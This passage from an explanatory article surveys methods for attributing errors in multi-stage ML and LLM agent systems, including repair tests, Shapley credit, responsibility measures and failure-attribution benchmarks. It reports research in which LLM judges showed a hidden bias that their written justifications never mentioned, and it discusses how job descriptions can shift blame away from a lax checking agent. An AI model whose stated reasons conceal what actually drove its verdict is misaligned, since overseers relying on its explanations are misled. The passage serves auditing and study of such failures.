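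Often no single component causes an error. The caption for another photograph mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had given "blender" a low score of 0.57, the language model had put it into an unlikely sentence, and the reranker had picked that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues argue that nobody can separate the three contributions by inspecting the output, so they intervene in the system instead.

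### Improvements that make the system worse

The language model in this test was not retrained. It might have coped with the teddy bear if its builders had retrained it on corrected word lists, but retraining does not always help. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that an update can improve an upstream model by that model's own measure but make a downstream model worse, even after engineers retrain the downstream model on the new output. The paper calls such updates self-defeating.

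To explain how this happens, they divide the downstream model's error into three parts. Let $v$ be the upstream model, $w$ the downstream model that training produced, and $L$ the expected downstream loss. Let $w^*$ be the best possible solution to the downstream task, $w^\dagger$ the best possible downstream model that has to work with $v$'s output, and $w^\dagger_H$ the best such model of the type the engineers use. Then

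$$L(w \circ v) - L(w^*) = \underbrace{L(w^\dagger \circ v) - L(w^*)}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{L(w^\dagger_H \circ v) - L(w^\dagger \circ v)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{L(w \circ v) - L(w^\dagger_H \circ v)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

Upstream error comes from information that $v$ lost or distorted, which no downstream model could restore. Approximation error arises when the downstream model is too simple to use what it gets. Estimation error arises when the downstream model has too little training data, or when training stops short of the best model of its type. If the four losses, ordered from the best possible solution to the trained model, are 5%, 9%, 12% and 15%, then the three errors are the differences between successive losses, or 4, 3 and 3 percentage points.

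A better upstream model can increase any of the three. In one illustration, the upstream model predicts points in a plane and the downstream model separates two classes of points with a straight line. The improved predictions are closer to the truth, but the true classes have a curved boundary, so the line now misclassifies more points. In another, the downstream model can fit a curved boundary but has only six training examples, too few to find the right curve.

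The same thing happened in a realistic system for self-driving cars. Two side-by-side cameras photograph the road, and an upstream model estimates each pixel's disparity, which is how far a point shifts between the two images. Nearby points shift more than distant ones, and depth equals a constant divided by disparity. Downstream models use the resulting 3D map to detect cars and pedestrians.

Wu and colleagues trained one version of the upstream model to minimise errors in depth and another to minimise errors in disparity. The second version had a lower average disparity error, 1.21 instead of 1.28. But with that version, the retrained car detector's average precision, a score that rises when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms, fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The average precision of a car detector with a different design also fell, from 33.64 to 32.78.

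The reason is that the two losses weight errors differently. If the constant is 400, a disparity of 40 pixels means a depth of 10 metres, and a disparity of 8 pixels means 50 metres. If the model underestimates each disparity by one pixel, the depth of the nearby point is off by 0.3 metres and that of the distant point by 7 metres. Training on depth error therefore concentrates on distant points, while training on disparity error weights both errors equally.

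| Distance | Disparity error, trained on depth | Disparity error, trained on disparity |
|---|---|---|
| All points | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Up to 20 metres | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| 20 to 40 metres | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| Over 40 metres | 1.12 | 1.20 |

The new version of the upstream model was more accurate nearby and less accurate further away. Most cars in the dataset are fairly far away, so the upstream error affecting the car detector probably rose. The upstream model was trained correctly, but its success metric gave weight to points that mattered little for finding cars.

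Pedestrian detection should have improved, because the evaluation counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new estimates were more accurate. But one detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64, and the other's barely changed (43.02 to 43.10). Both detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained the detectors only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the new estimates raised the first detector's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and the second's from 44.10 to 46.14. The upstream output had become more useful for this task, and the problem was how the downstream model learned from it. Restricting the training data only partly fixed the first detector, whose score was still no higher than its original 34.42.

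The first car detector scored 68.06 when it was given the true disparities instead of estimates. A usual repair test would therefore have correctly identified disparity estimation as the component to work on. But the next actual improvement to disparity estimation made car detection worse. A repair test measures the value of a perfect correction, and a partial improvement may provide none of that value.

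Two upstream models can also interfere with each other. Suppose two filters check the health assistant's answers. Out of 100 harmful answers, one filter catches 80 and the other catches 60, including the 20 that the first one misses, so together they catch all 100. The company then replaces the weaker filter with one that catches 80. If these are the same 80 that the first filter catches, the pair now misses 20. Wu and colleagues call this upstream compatibility error, because the best choice for one model depends on the other.

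### Dividing the credit for two repairs

The separate gains roughly added up in the captioning system, but they don't have to. Suppose the health assistant answers 60% of test questions correctly. Repairing the retriever raises this to 62%, repairing the reranker raises it to 64%, and repairing both raises it to 85%. This could happen if the retriever usually misses the best page and the reranker usually fails to choose that page when the retriever does find it.

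Repair A alone gains 2 points and repair B alone gains 4, which add up to only 6 of the 25 points available. An auditor who tested one stage at a time would conclude that neither matters much. But both seem to matter a lot when one repair is undone in the fully repaired system. Undoing A loses 21 points and undoing B loses 23, which add up to more than the whole gain.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over the possible orders of repair.

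| Order of repair | Points credited to A | Points credited to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 2 | 23 |
| B first, then A | 21 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 11.5 | 13.5 |

For $n$ stages, let $v(S)$ be the system's result when the auditor has repaired the stages in the set $S$. The value of stage $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

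The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the stages in $S$ come before $i$. *Compositional RL* (2026) states that this is the only rule with four properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable stages get equal shares, a stage that never changes anything gets zero, and if two measures of success are added together, so are their shares.

These properties make the rule consistent, but the division is still a convention. In the example, 19 of the 25 points appear only when both stages work, and the rule gives each stage half of them. No experiment could show that 9.5 of those points belong to the retriever. A company that repairs only one stage will gain 2 or 4 points, not 11.5 or 13.5, so an audit report should give all four accuracy figures as well as the shares.

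The exact calculation requires testing every combination, which means $2^n$ versions of a system with $n$ stages, or 1,024 versions for ten stages. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Who's the MVP?* for agents with four modules (planning, reasoning, action and reflection). They started with a small default model in every module and replaced it with the model under test in all 16 combinations.

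*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a language model: planning instructions, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-checking. On questions that require several searches, adding tools to the small model Llama 3.1 8B raised its score by an average of 0.177 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding planning instructions lowered it by an average of 0.029.

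Whether a part helped also depended on which others were present. Over ten runs, adding reasoning instructions lowered the average score from 0.233 to 0.215 when the agent had only tools, but raised it from 0.193 to 0.220 when it had tools and self-checking. Both differences are smaller than the usual variation between runs, so the reversal is suggestive at best. The additions mattered much less for a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five.

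Liu points out that the tool instructions included the command for submitting an answer, so agents without tools also lacked that command. Part of the high value for tools, 0.177, therefore reflects being able to answer at all. The value of a part always depends on what the experimenter puts in its place, so an auditor who removes a stage measures something different from one who replaces it with an ordinary alternative.

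### When either fault would have been enough

Repairing a faulty stage may not change the output if another stage has a fault with the same effect. Suppose the retriever drops the only page with the kidney warning, and the 120-word limit in the prompt would make the generator omit the warning even if it had the page. The warning stays missing if the auditor repairs only the retriever or lifts only the word limit, so testing each repair separately would wrongly suggest that neither stage is at fault.

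Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility that covers such cases. It equals

$$\frac{1}{N+1},$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive and the degree is 1. For the missing warning, $N = 1$, because once the auditor repairs one fault, the outcome depends on the other. Each fault has a degree of 1/2.

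The Shapley value would also give each fault half here, but the two measures can differ. When the company's page replaced the hospital page, removing either the bonus or the click term put the hospital page back. Each therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1, while the Shapley value again gives each half. Degrees of responsibility don't add up to a fixed total, so it would be wrong to present them as shares of the blame.

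The result also depends on how much detail the auditor includes in the model. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock would have broken it. If the model records only who threw, both are causes, each with a degree of 1/2. If it also records that Suzy's rock arrived first, Billy's degree drops to 0 because his rock never hit the bottle, while Suzy's stays at 1/2.

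The same applies to the missing warning. According to the trace, the page never reached the generator, so the word limit could not have cut the warning. In the more detailed model, the retriever has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and the prompt has none. This is a reasonable judgement about what happened but a poor guide to repairs, because the company still has to fix both the retriever and the prompt. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later restatement of the theory, adds that the degree can depend on which hypothetical changes are allowed. An auditor should therefore state which alternatives they considered possible.

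Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility because blame also depends on what a person knew or should have known. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. An engineer who writes a word limit without knowing that the retriever often drops warnings is in a similar position.

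### Testing without a correct answer

To repair a stage, someone has to know what its output should have been. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) avoids this requirement by changing the system's input in ways that shouldn't matter much and checking which stages' outputs change. For example, it adds artificial fog to a photograph and compares each stage's output with its output for the original.

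Each part has its own rules. In a foggy picture, an object detector may miss objects but must not report new ones, must give the remaining objects the same labels, and must place them almost exactly where they were. The system fails a test if any part breaks any of its rules. Every part then gets a failure contribution and a weight:

$$FC_i = \frac{\text{failed tests in which part } i \text{ broke a rule}}{\text{all failed tests}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{FC_i}{\sum_j FC_j}.$$

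Suppose an auditor rephrases questions to the health assistant, and the system fails 100 of these tests. If the retriever broke a rule in 80 of the failures and the generator in 40, their contributions are 0.8 and 0.4. Dividing each contribution by their sum, 1.2, gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

The main trial used a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which a detector finds objects near the track and sends some of them to specialised classifiers. The detector had the highest score under every type of corruption listed. With artificial fog, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. Weights calculated with the formula should add up to 1, but the published scores add up to between about 0.1 and 1.05, depending on the corruption, so the ranking of the components is more informative than the scores themselves.

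Chowdhury and D'Souza describe *SETA*'s results as correlations, not causes. If fog shifts the detector's frame around a speed sign, the classifier gets a different image and may misread the sign, and the score counts a violation for both components. In a simpler check with three independent image classifiers, *SETA* estimated each one's accuracy to within about 2 points but ranked the two weakest in the wrong order. It can suggest which component to test first, and a repair test can then establish whether that component is the cause.

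An experimenter can also damage a stage's input on purpose. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, tested a pipeline of three language-model stages. The first made a decision, the second audited it, and the third was supposed to rescue difficult cases. The pipeline received 60 cases based on consumer complaints, each in a clean version and three damaged versions with shortened, incomplete or contradictory evidence.

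The success rate fell in all nine comparisons between clean and damaged evidence. The proportion of outputs in the correct format never fell and rose in most comparisons, so monitoring only the format would have missed the damage. Whenever the audit stage produced a well-formed output for a damaged case, it reported the damage, but the last stage did not recover any damaged case. These results come from one run of one model, GLM-5.2, and the scoring relied partly on the model's own judgements. Even so, they are a reason to test a safety stage by what happens after it raises an alarm.

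### Preferences that nobody set

A similar method, the matched-pair test, can reveal what a stage favours. The experimenter gives a model two versions of the same material that differ in one detail, such as the name of a website, and compares its choices. This is especially useful for rented language models, because a company that uses one as a reranker or judge cannot inspect its training.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models that search for products, hotels or research papers and choose what to show the user. It compared items that met the same requirements but came from different websites, and rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position. All 12 models favoured some websites over others, and their preferences were largely the same. In hotel searches, for example, ten models favoured Booking.com and half of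 them avoided Expedia.

The preference for certain websites often outweighed the requirements. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose exactly one. When the worse item came from a favoured website and the better one from a disfavoured website, the typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the websites the other way round, it did so 2% of the time.

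Real items differ in more than their website, so Song and colleagues also swapped the web addresses and site names within pairs and left the rest of the text unchanged. The model was 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to choose the same product under a favoured name than under a disfavoured one. The effect was 9 to 21 points for research papers and 3 to 24 points for hotels, though some of the smaller hotel effects could be due to chance.

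They then showed how such a preference can arise by training three small models to choose between products from invented shops. The training label always rewarded the product that met the request better, whichever shop sold it. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the examples, the models learned to use the name as a shortcut to the reward, and later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. When the name appeared on the better product half of the time, they had no preference.

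Training on balanced examples also removed an existing preference for Amazon over three other shops. The models chose Amazon 54% to 63% of the time before this training and 50% to 52% afterwards. Changing the prompt was less reliable. Telling the models that the web address had nothing to do with the price had almost no effect, but adding the same price to both descriptions reduced the preference by 3 to 28 points, apparently because the models had been using the shop's name to fill in missing prices.

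A preference for a source is sometimes justified. A website's name can be evidence when a description is incomplete, and the owner of a health assistant may well want it to favour hospitals. A matched-pair test can detect a preference and measure its strength, but someone still has to decide whether the system should have it.

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added invented publication dates to passages and had seven older language models rerank them. The top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average. But the passage originally ranked first had always received the oldest date, so any reshuffling would have made the top ten look newer. They also tested pairs of equally relevant passages, giving the older date to whichever passage the model had preferred. Depending on the model, 9% to 25% of the choices reversed. There was no comparison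 in which both passages had the same date, so it is unclear how many would have reversed anyway.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) has a stronger design because it tests each pair of answers with the labels both ways round. Language models judged pairs in which one answer was labelled as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then judged them again with the labels swapped. They favoured the answers labelled as new. On one dataset, the swap shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and a Gemini model's by 4%. The models had to justify their verdicts, but no justification mentioned the labels, so an auditor who relied on the written reasons in a trace would have found no sign of this preference.

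*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no strong preference for text written by language models in either a ranker or a judge, although researchers have worried that language models favour such text. The test compared 4,000 query-document pairs, divided equally among relevance levels, with versions that a language model had rewritten.

The result can also depend on which detail an experiment varies. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of indicating a user's race or gender, including dialect. An audit that used only one of them would have disagreed with the majority about which group did better in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Varying several signals separately is therefore safer. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) does this with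 five signs of a paper's authority while keeping the paper's content the same.

### What repair tests need and what they miss

A repair test works only if the auditor can extract, understand and replace a stage's output. This is possible with word lists, captions and lists of pages, but not with the numbers a retriever computes for each page, although the auditor can still edit the resulting list of pages. A recommender that is a single generative model has no such list to edit, and outsiders usually can't replace any stage's output.

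The correction also contains an objective. In the captioning test, the best caption was the one most workers chose. If the people who repair the health assistant's reranker follow the same incomplete guidelines as the people who labeled its training data, they will find nothing to improve. A repair therefore needs instructions that match the system's purpose and people who know the subject.

Language models also make these experiments harder because the same input can lead to different results. In Liu's experiment, the agent with tools alone scored 0.284 in the initial run but averaged 0.233 over ten runs. The auditor therefore has to repeat both the original and the repaired version, which takes a lot of computation when an agent takes many steps and each replay can go a different way.

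Most repair tests also leave the later stages unchanged. Those stages may have learned to compensate for the fault that the auditor corrects, so the test can show a loss that would disappear after retraining. It can also miss a loss that appears only after retraining. The pedestrian detector, for example, got worse because of noisy training examples, not because of the pictures in the test.

The test also does not cover feedback from users. Rerunning last year's questions without the bonus for the company's own pages changes the lists, but not the clicks already used to train the reranker. To measure how the bonus affects the reranker through clicks, the company would have to run a version without the bonus for some of its users and train a separate reranker on their clicks alone.

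## Finding the faulty step in retrieval and agent systems

To use a repair test, an auditor must be able to run the system many times. Often, though, an investigation starts with the trace of a single wrong answer, and someone has to use it to find the source of the error. Researchers have proposed rules for tracing errors this way and tested how often the resulting verdicts match those of human experts.

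### Three verdicts on one wrong answer

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, work backwards from the answer. Their system has four stages: chunking, which cuts documents into passages, and then retrieval, reranking and generation. Chunking can cause errors of its own. On the question of why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, their retriever missed the passage with the answer because it mentioned only "the country". For an answer that is known to be wrong, their procedure is:

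1. Calculate what share of the needed passages reached the generator. If the share is above a threshold, the generator caused the error.
2. Otherwise, compare this share with the share that the retriever found. If it fell, the reranker caused the error.
3. Otherwise, check whether the needed passages contain the key concepts in the question. If they don't, chunking caused the error. If they do, the retriever did.

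In *Doctor-RAG*, Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) study systems in which a language model writes its own search queries. They first set aside answers that are correct but in the wrong format. If the retrieved evidence was sufficient, they attribute the error to the model's reasoning. If it was insufficient, they attribute the error to the retriever when the query was specific and named the right things, and to the query when it was vague or rested on a false assumption. When a run contains several errors, they classify it by the earliest one. The scheme has no category for reranker errors.

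Suppose the health assistant also writes its own queries. For the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, it searches for "ibuprofen side effects". A good answer needs two passages, one saying that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and one with the kidney warning. Both are in the retriever's 100 pages, but only the blood-pressure passage is in the reranker's five. The generator ignores that passage and answers that the combination is safe.

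| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leung and colleagues, threshold of 40% | Generator | It received half of the needed passages, which counts as enough |
| Leung and colleagues, threshold of 60% | Reranker | Half is not enough, and the share fell from 100% to 50% at this stage |
| Jiao and colleagues | Search query | The evidence was incomplete, and the query left out the blood-pressure tablets |

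There was a mistake at all three points, so every verdict is true, but the company would go to a different team depending on which one it followed. Engineers also choose the threshold, and one who sets it low will find more generator errors. None of the verdicts shows which repair would work. For example, a better query might bring the kidney warning into the top five, but the generator could still ignore it.

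Leung and colleagues compared their procedure with their own manual labels for 377 wrong answers, and the two agreed on the faulty stage 57.8% of the time. The manual labels marked the earliest stage that went wrong, whereas the procedure checks the generator first. This may explain why, of the 161 errors manually assigned to retrieval, the procedure assigned 40 to the generator. The other designs they tried agreed with the manual labels even less.

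The researchers then used the diagnoses to change how the system split documents and to pass more passages to the generator, and wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. The generator's share of the errors rose from 33% to 54%, although nobody had changed the generator and its error count hardly moved (272 before, 288 after). An auditor who compared only the shares would have thought the generator had become much worse.

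Jiao and colleagues report 81.3% accuracy for their diagnosis model, but they scored it against labels from a larger model that had also supplied the diagnosis model's training examples. The figure therefore measures how well the small model imitates the large one, not how often either is right. The repair results are better evidence of whether the diagnoses are right. When the two models agreed on the type of error, the matching repair produced a correct answer in 22.1% of cases, compared with 10.5% when they disagreed.

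### From stages to steps

Agents are harder to diagnose because their steps have no fixed order and the same component may act many times. Agent-level attribution identifies the responsible component, and step-level attribution identifies the exact action. If a search agent acts at steps 3, 7 and 12 and makes the crucial mistake at step 7, a diagnosis of "search agent, step 12" identifies the right agent but the wrong step.

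Work on finding the faulty step largely starts from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark in which experts labelled the responsible agent and step in 184 failed runs. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports that these runs came from 127 systems. The benchmark has two parts: runs of automatically generated systems, which average 9 steps, and runs of hand-built systems, which average 29 (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026).

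The benchmark's target is the decisive error, which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define formally. Take a failed run, replace the action at step $t$ with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the system continue. If the new run $\tilde\tau_t$ succeeds, written $Z(\tilde\tau_t) = 1$, then step $t$ is a decisive error. The label is the earliest such step:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tilde\tau_t) = 1\,\}.$$

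This is a repair test on a single action. Most automated methods have a language model read the trace and name a step, without running the test.

Current models find the faulty step moderately well in short runs. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found the labelled step in 52% of short runs and 36% of long ones, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 found it in 46% and 39%. The long-run scores change in increments of 3.6 points, which implies that the test set had only about 28 long runs. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first filter out the steps that look normal, then give the language model only the suspicious steps and their neighbours. Their best combination found the right step in 59% of short runs and 31% of long ones, or 50% overall, and named the right agent 72% of the time.

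Many wrong verdicts are only a few steps off. According to *DeFA* (2026), three recent models that read the Who&When runs step by step found the exact faulty step 22% to 27% of the time but came within three steps of it about 60% of the time. Coming within three steps is not very impressive in a run with nine steps.

Some of the exact hits need no understanding at all. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes comparing each method with rules that always name the first, middle or last step. If $A_{\text{pos}}$ is the accuracy of the best of these rules, a method's real contribution is

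$$L = \text{accuracy} - A_{\text{pos}}.$$

Jin and colleagues found that always naming the first step as the faulty one is right for 16% of the short runs in Who&When but only 2% of the long ones. Their own method scored 45% on the short runs, so it improves on simple guessing there by at most 29 points. It scored 91% on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but it had trained on other runs from that benchmark, and random guessing was right 26% of the time. A company using such a method on its own system should expect results closer to the scores on benchmarks the method wasn't trained on.

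### What full traces add

Faulty steps are hard to find partly because the records are incomplete. Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from such logs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, records the full input, output and tool calls for every step, and metadata on the agents' configuration and the system's design for every run. It also includes a working copy of each system, so researchers can rerun it from any step.

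Of 380 recorded runs, 220 failed. Experts labelled the failures independently, then discussed the uncertain ones. Their initial agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step. The step labels are less certain than the agent labels, which limits how much we can conclude from a high score for identifying the step.

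An agent that searched the trace for relevant information was the best method that did not re-run the system. The table shows its accuracy when it also had the correct answer to the original task, and the step accuracy of a version that could re-run the system.

| System | How it works | Failed runs | Agent | Step | Step, with re-running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent | Assembles a team of agents for each task | 85 | 67.1% | 30.6% | 32.9% |
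| Magentic-One | Agents with fixed roles | 91 | 67.0% | 30.8% | 33.0% |
| SWE-Agent | One agent with software tools | 44 | 63.6% | 29.6% | 34.1% |
| Average | | | 65.9% | 30.3% | 33.3% |

When Chen and colleagues withheld the correct answer, average accuracy without re-running fell to 59.1% for identifying the faulty agent and 26.1% for identifying the faulty step. Withholding parts of the trace lowered accuracy more. Step accuracy was 23% without the metadata, 19% without the inputs, and 17% without either. Agent accuracy fell less, from 66% to 54%, probably because the outputs alone often show which agent did what. The inputs to each step are clearly worth logging.

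Of these methods, re-running the system from a suspected step most closely matches the definition of a decisive error, so the small gain of about six more correct verdicts in 220 runs is a little surprising. The method re-runs only from steps already listed as suspects, so it cannot find a faulty step that is missing from the list.

Later methods improved on earlier scores for Captain-Agent but not for Magentic-One. Jin and colleagues trained a small network on the internal numbers a language model computes while processing a trace, and found the labelled step in 35.7% of Captain-Agent's failures and 27.0% of Magentic-One's. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) also used internal numbers, from the small model Qwen3.5-9B, and reached 35.7% and 23.2% without being given the correct answer.

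A shortlist of likely faulty steps may be more useful than a single answer. For Captain-Agent, Jin and colleagues' method included the labelled step in its top five suggestions 78% of the time. An auditor could run repair tests on those five steps instead of on every step.

### Why late steps attract suspicion

An early mistake often looks harmless next to the failures it causes. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the following steps trying to recover from an irrelevant page. A method that scores each step separately tends to identify one of the failed recovery attempts as the faulty step.

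Their remedy passes some of the suspicion back to earlier steps. Let $S_i$ be the suspicion score of step $i$ by itself, and $B_i$ the average score of the later steps, weighted by how strongly each of them depends on step $i$. The new score is

$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma B_i,$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. They estimate the dependence from attention, the weights with which a language model draws on earlier text.

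Suppose three steps have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, so step 3 looks worst. Step 2 draws only on step 1, while step 3 draws 80% on step 2 and 20% on step 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the new scores are 0.73, 1.2 and 0.7, so step 2 now looks worst. The method assumes that attention is a reasonable guide to which steps influenced which, and an auditor can check this with a repair test.

### Which step is the faulty one?

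Passing suspicion backwards makes sense only if the earliest cause is the right target, and researchers disagree about that. Suppose a team of agents runs the health assistant:

1. The search agent leaves the blood-pressure tablets out of its query and finds no warning.
2. The writing agent drafts an answer saying that the combination is safe.
3. The checking agent, whose instructions are to compare every medical claim with the official leaflet, approves the draft.
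4. The publishing agent sends it to the user.

Correcting the query at step 1 would have led to a correct answer, so step 1 is the decisive error under the definition in Who&When. But a proper check at step 3 would also have led to a correct answer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps can meet the definition and that the benchmarks choose the earliest by convention.

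Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Taken literally, this would be step 4, because any agent could have objected until then. They avoid this result by considering the agents' roles. If a later agent's explicit job is to catch an error, the run remains recoverable until that agent fails to catch it. The faulty step under their rule is therefore step 3.

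This makes the verdict depend on the job descriptions. If the company deleted the checking agent's instruction to compare claims with the leaflet, the faulty step would move from step 3 to an earlier one, even if the agent behaved exactly as before. The company could therefore improve the agent's record by assigning it fewer checks. But always choosing the earliest error would hide a checker that approves everything.

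Benchmarks differ in which events they label. *DCFA* (2026) notes that AgentErrorBench marks the mistakes that set off a chain of further errors, while TRAIL marks every error in a run. *TelemetrySuffBench* separates a fault's origin from the moment it takes effect, the first visible deviation, later symptoms and the final failure. These can be far apart, because a wrong setting can sit unused for months before a request activates it. Scores on benchmarks that label different events are not comparable, even when all the scores are called "step accuracy".

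The counterfactual definition also has a problem with chance. Jiao and colleagues simply ran failed questions again from the beginning, with no diagnosis at all, and 7% to 17% of the answers came out right, depending on the system and model. As in any repair test on a language model, the auditor therefore has to repeat both versions, here from the same step, and compare

$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{step } t \text{ corrected}) - \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{step } t \text{ run again without correction}).$$

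A step matters if correcting it clearly improves the result. Several steps may meet this test, and the size of each improvement shows which correction helps most, information that is lost when a single step is labeled as faulty.

### Whether one correct answer exists

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that looking for a single faulty step is a mistake. They collected 289 logs from 121 system configurations and, after technical interviews and a trial, hired three experts to examine every step. For each step, the experts stated whether it contributed to the failure, why, and what the agent should have done instead. The instructions deliberately did not describe what a good run looks like.

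The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. Some of this disagreement reflects different ideas of the right strategy. If an agent starts a task by writing code, an analyst who expected it to search the web first will see an error there, while an analyst who finds both approaches acceptable will look for the error in a later step. In and colleagues keep all the labels and rank steps by the share of experts who marked them, so a step that all three marked ranks above one that two marked.

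They also claim that language models have looked bad at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. When they sampled several verdicts from a model, the verdicts covered much of the range of expert opinion, and the model's reasons were similar to the experts'.

The lack of a single correct answer probably doesn't explain all of the models' errors. *VERSE* (2026) reports a test in which it cannot explain them, because the researchers put a single, known fault into each of 1,354 recorded runs. Their diagnosing model named the type of fault correctly on its first try 62% of the time, but the exact step only 37% of the time, and came within one step 57% of the time. The experts also disagreed partly because their instructions were open-ended. With a shared definition, TraceElephant's annotators agreed well above chance, although a shared definition can also hide a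 real difference of opinion.

The ranking by In and colleagues seems the better format for an audit report because it shows which findings any competent reader would accept and which depend on a view of how the system ought to work. Disagreements about objectives are often disagreements about that view.

### What models encode but do not report

Zheng and colleagues asked whether models that name the wrong step lack the relevant information or have it but fail to use it in their answers. They ran failed traces through seven small open models and recorded the models' internal numbers at the end of each step. They then trained a linear probe, a formula that scores each step by multiplying each number by a learned weight and adding the results. The highest-scoring step is the probe's prediction of the faulty one.

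On short runs, Qwen 2.5 7B named the step labelled as faulty at most 14% of the time with any of three prompts, while the probe found it 48% of the time. On long runs, the figures were 7% and 29%. Probes had higher step accuracy than prompts for all seven models.

The researchers also identified which parts of the models tend to attend to the faulty step and which parts write the answer, then fed the location from the first into the second. This raised the same model's accuracy from 14% to 30% on short runs without retraining, but only from 7% to 11% on long runs.

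So the models' internal numbers hold at least some of the information. But unlike the prompted model, the probe was trained on labelled failures, so part of the gap may come from the probe learning patterns in the benchmark, such as where in a run the labelled step usually falls. The models are also tiny by current standards. GPT-5.6 Terra, with an ordinary prompt, scored higher on the short runs than any of the probes. The gap may be smaller in larger models, but outsiders cannot test this on closed models because they cannot read the internal numbers.

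A model's written verdict is therefore weak evidence that it found nothing else. An auditor screening traces with an open model could compare its answer with a probe's output and run repair tests where they disagree.

### Controlled replay in a live system

Companies that run their own systems can do more than read traces. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes customer service at Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. Keeta was replacing a rented model, GPT-5.4, with its own smaller one, and wanted the new model to learn from its mistakes. It had to know which failures the model had caused, because a model that trains on failures caused by a broken tool learns to work around the tool.

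An outside language model inspects conversations continuously. Its prompts leave out which model produced a conversation and how earlier checks rated it, so it judges only from the conversation and the order data. An independent reviewer then challenges the finding. Only confirmed failures are attributed to one of five possible causes.

| Cause | Typical evidence | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
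| Model | The error recurs with the same context and working tools | The model trains on a corrected decision |
| Written policy or prompt | The instructions are wrong, unclear or contradictory | Staff revise them |
| Tool or surrounding software | Data in the wrong format, or a request sent to the wrong place | Engineers repair it |
| The inspection itself | An unsupported verdict, or reviewers who disagree | Staff recalibrate the inspection and discard the label |
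| Infrastructure | A timeout or a missing file | Engineers fix it and draw no conclusion about quality |

Where possible, Keeta replays the conversation and changes the model, the written instructions, or the tools, one at a time. If the failure disappears only when the tools change, the tools caused it. If the replays cannot isolate a cause, the case keeps the label "multi-cause" or "unknown".

That label matters because changing one thing at a time cannot identify the cause when either of two faults would have been enough to produce the failure, as when both the retriever and the word limit kept out the kidney warning. A scheme that always had to name one cause would pick one more or less at random, or blame the model by default. None of the step accuracy scores described above gives credit for an answer of "unknown".

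For failures that involve the model, Keeta looks for the earliest unacceptable decision. If a tool or another component made that decision, the case goes to the engineers even if the model made mistakes later, because the earlier error had already corrupted the situation the model was working from.

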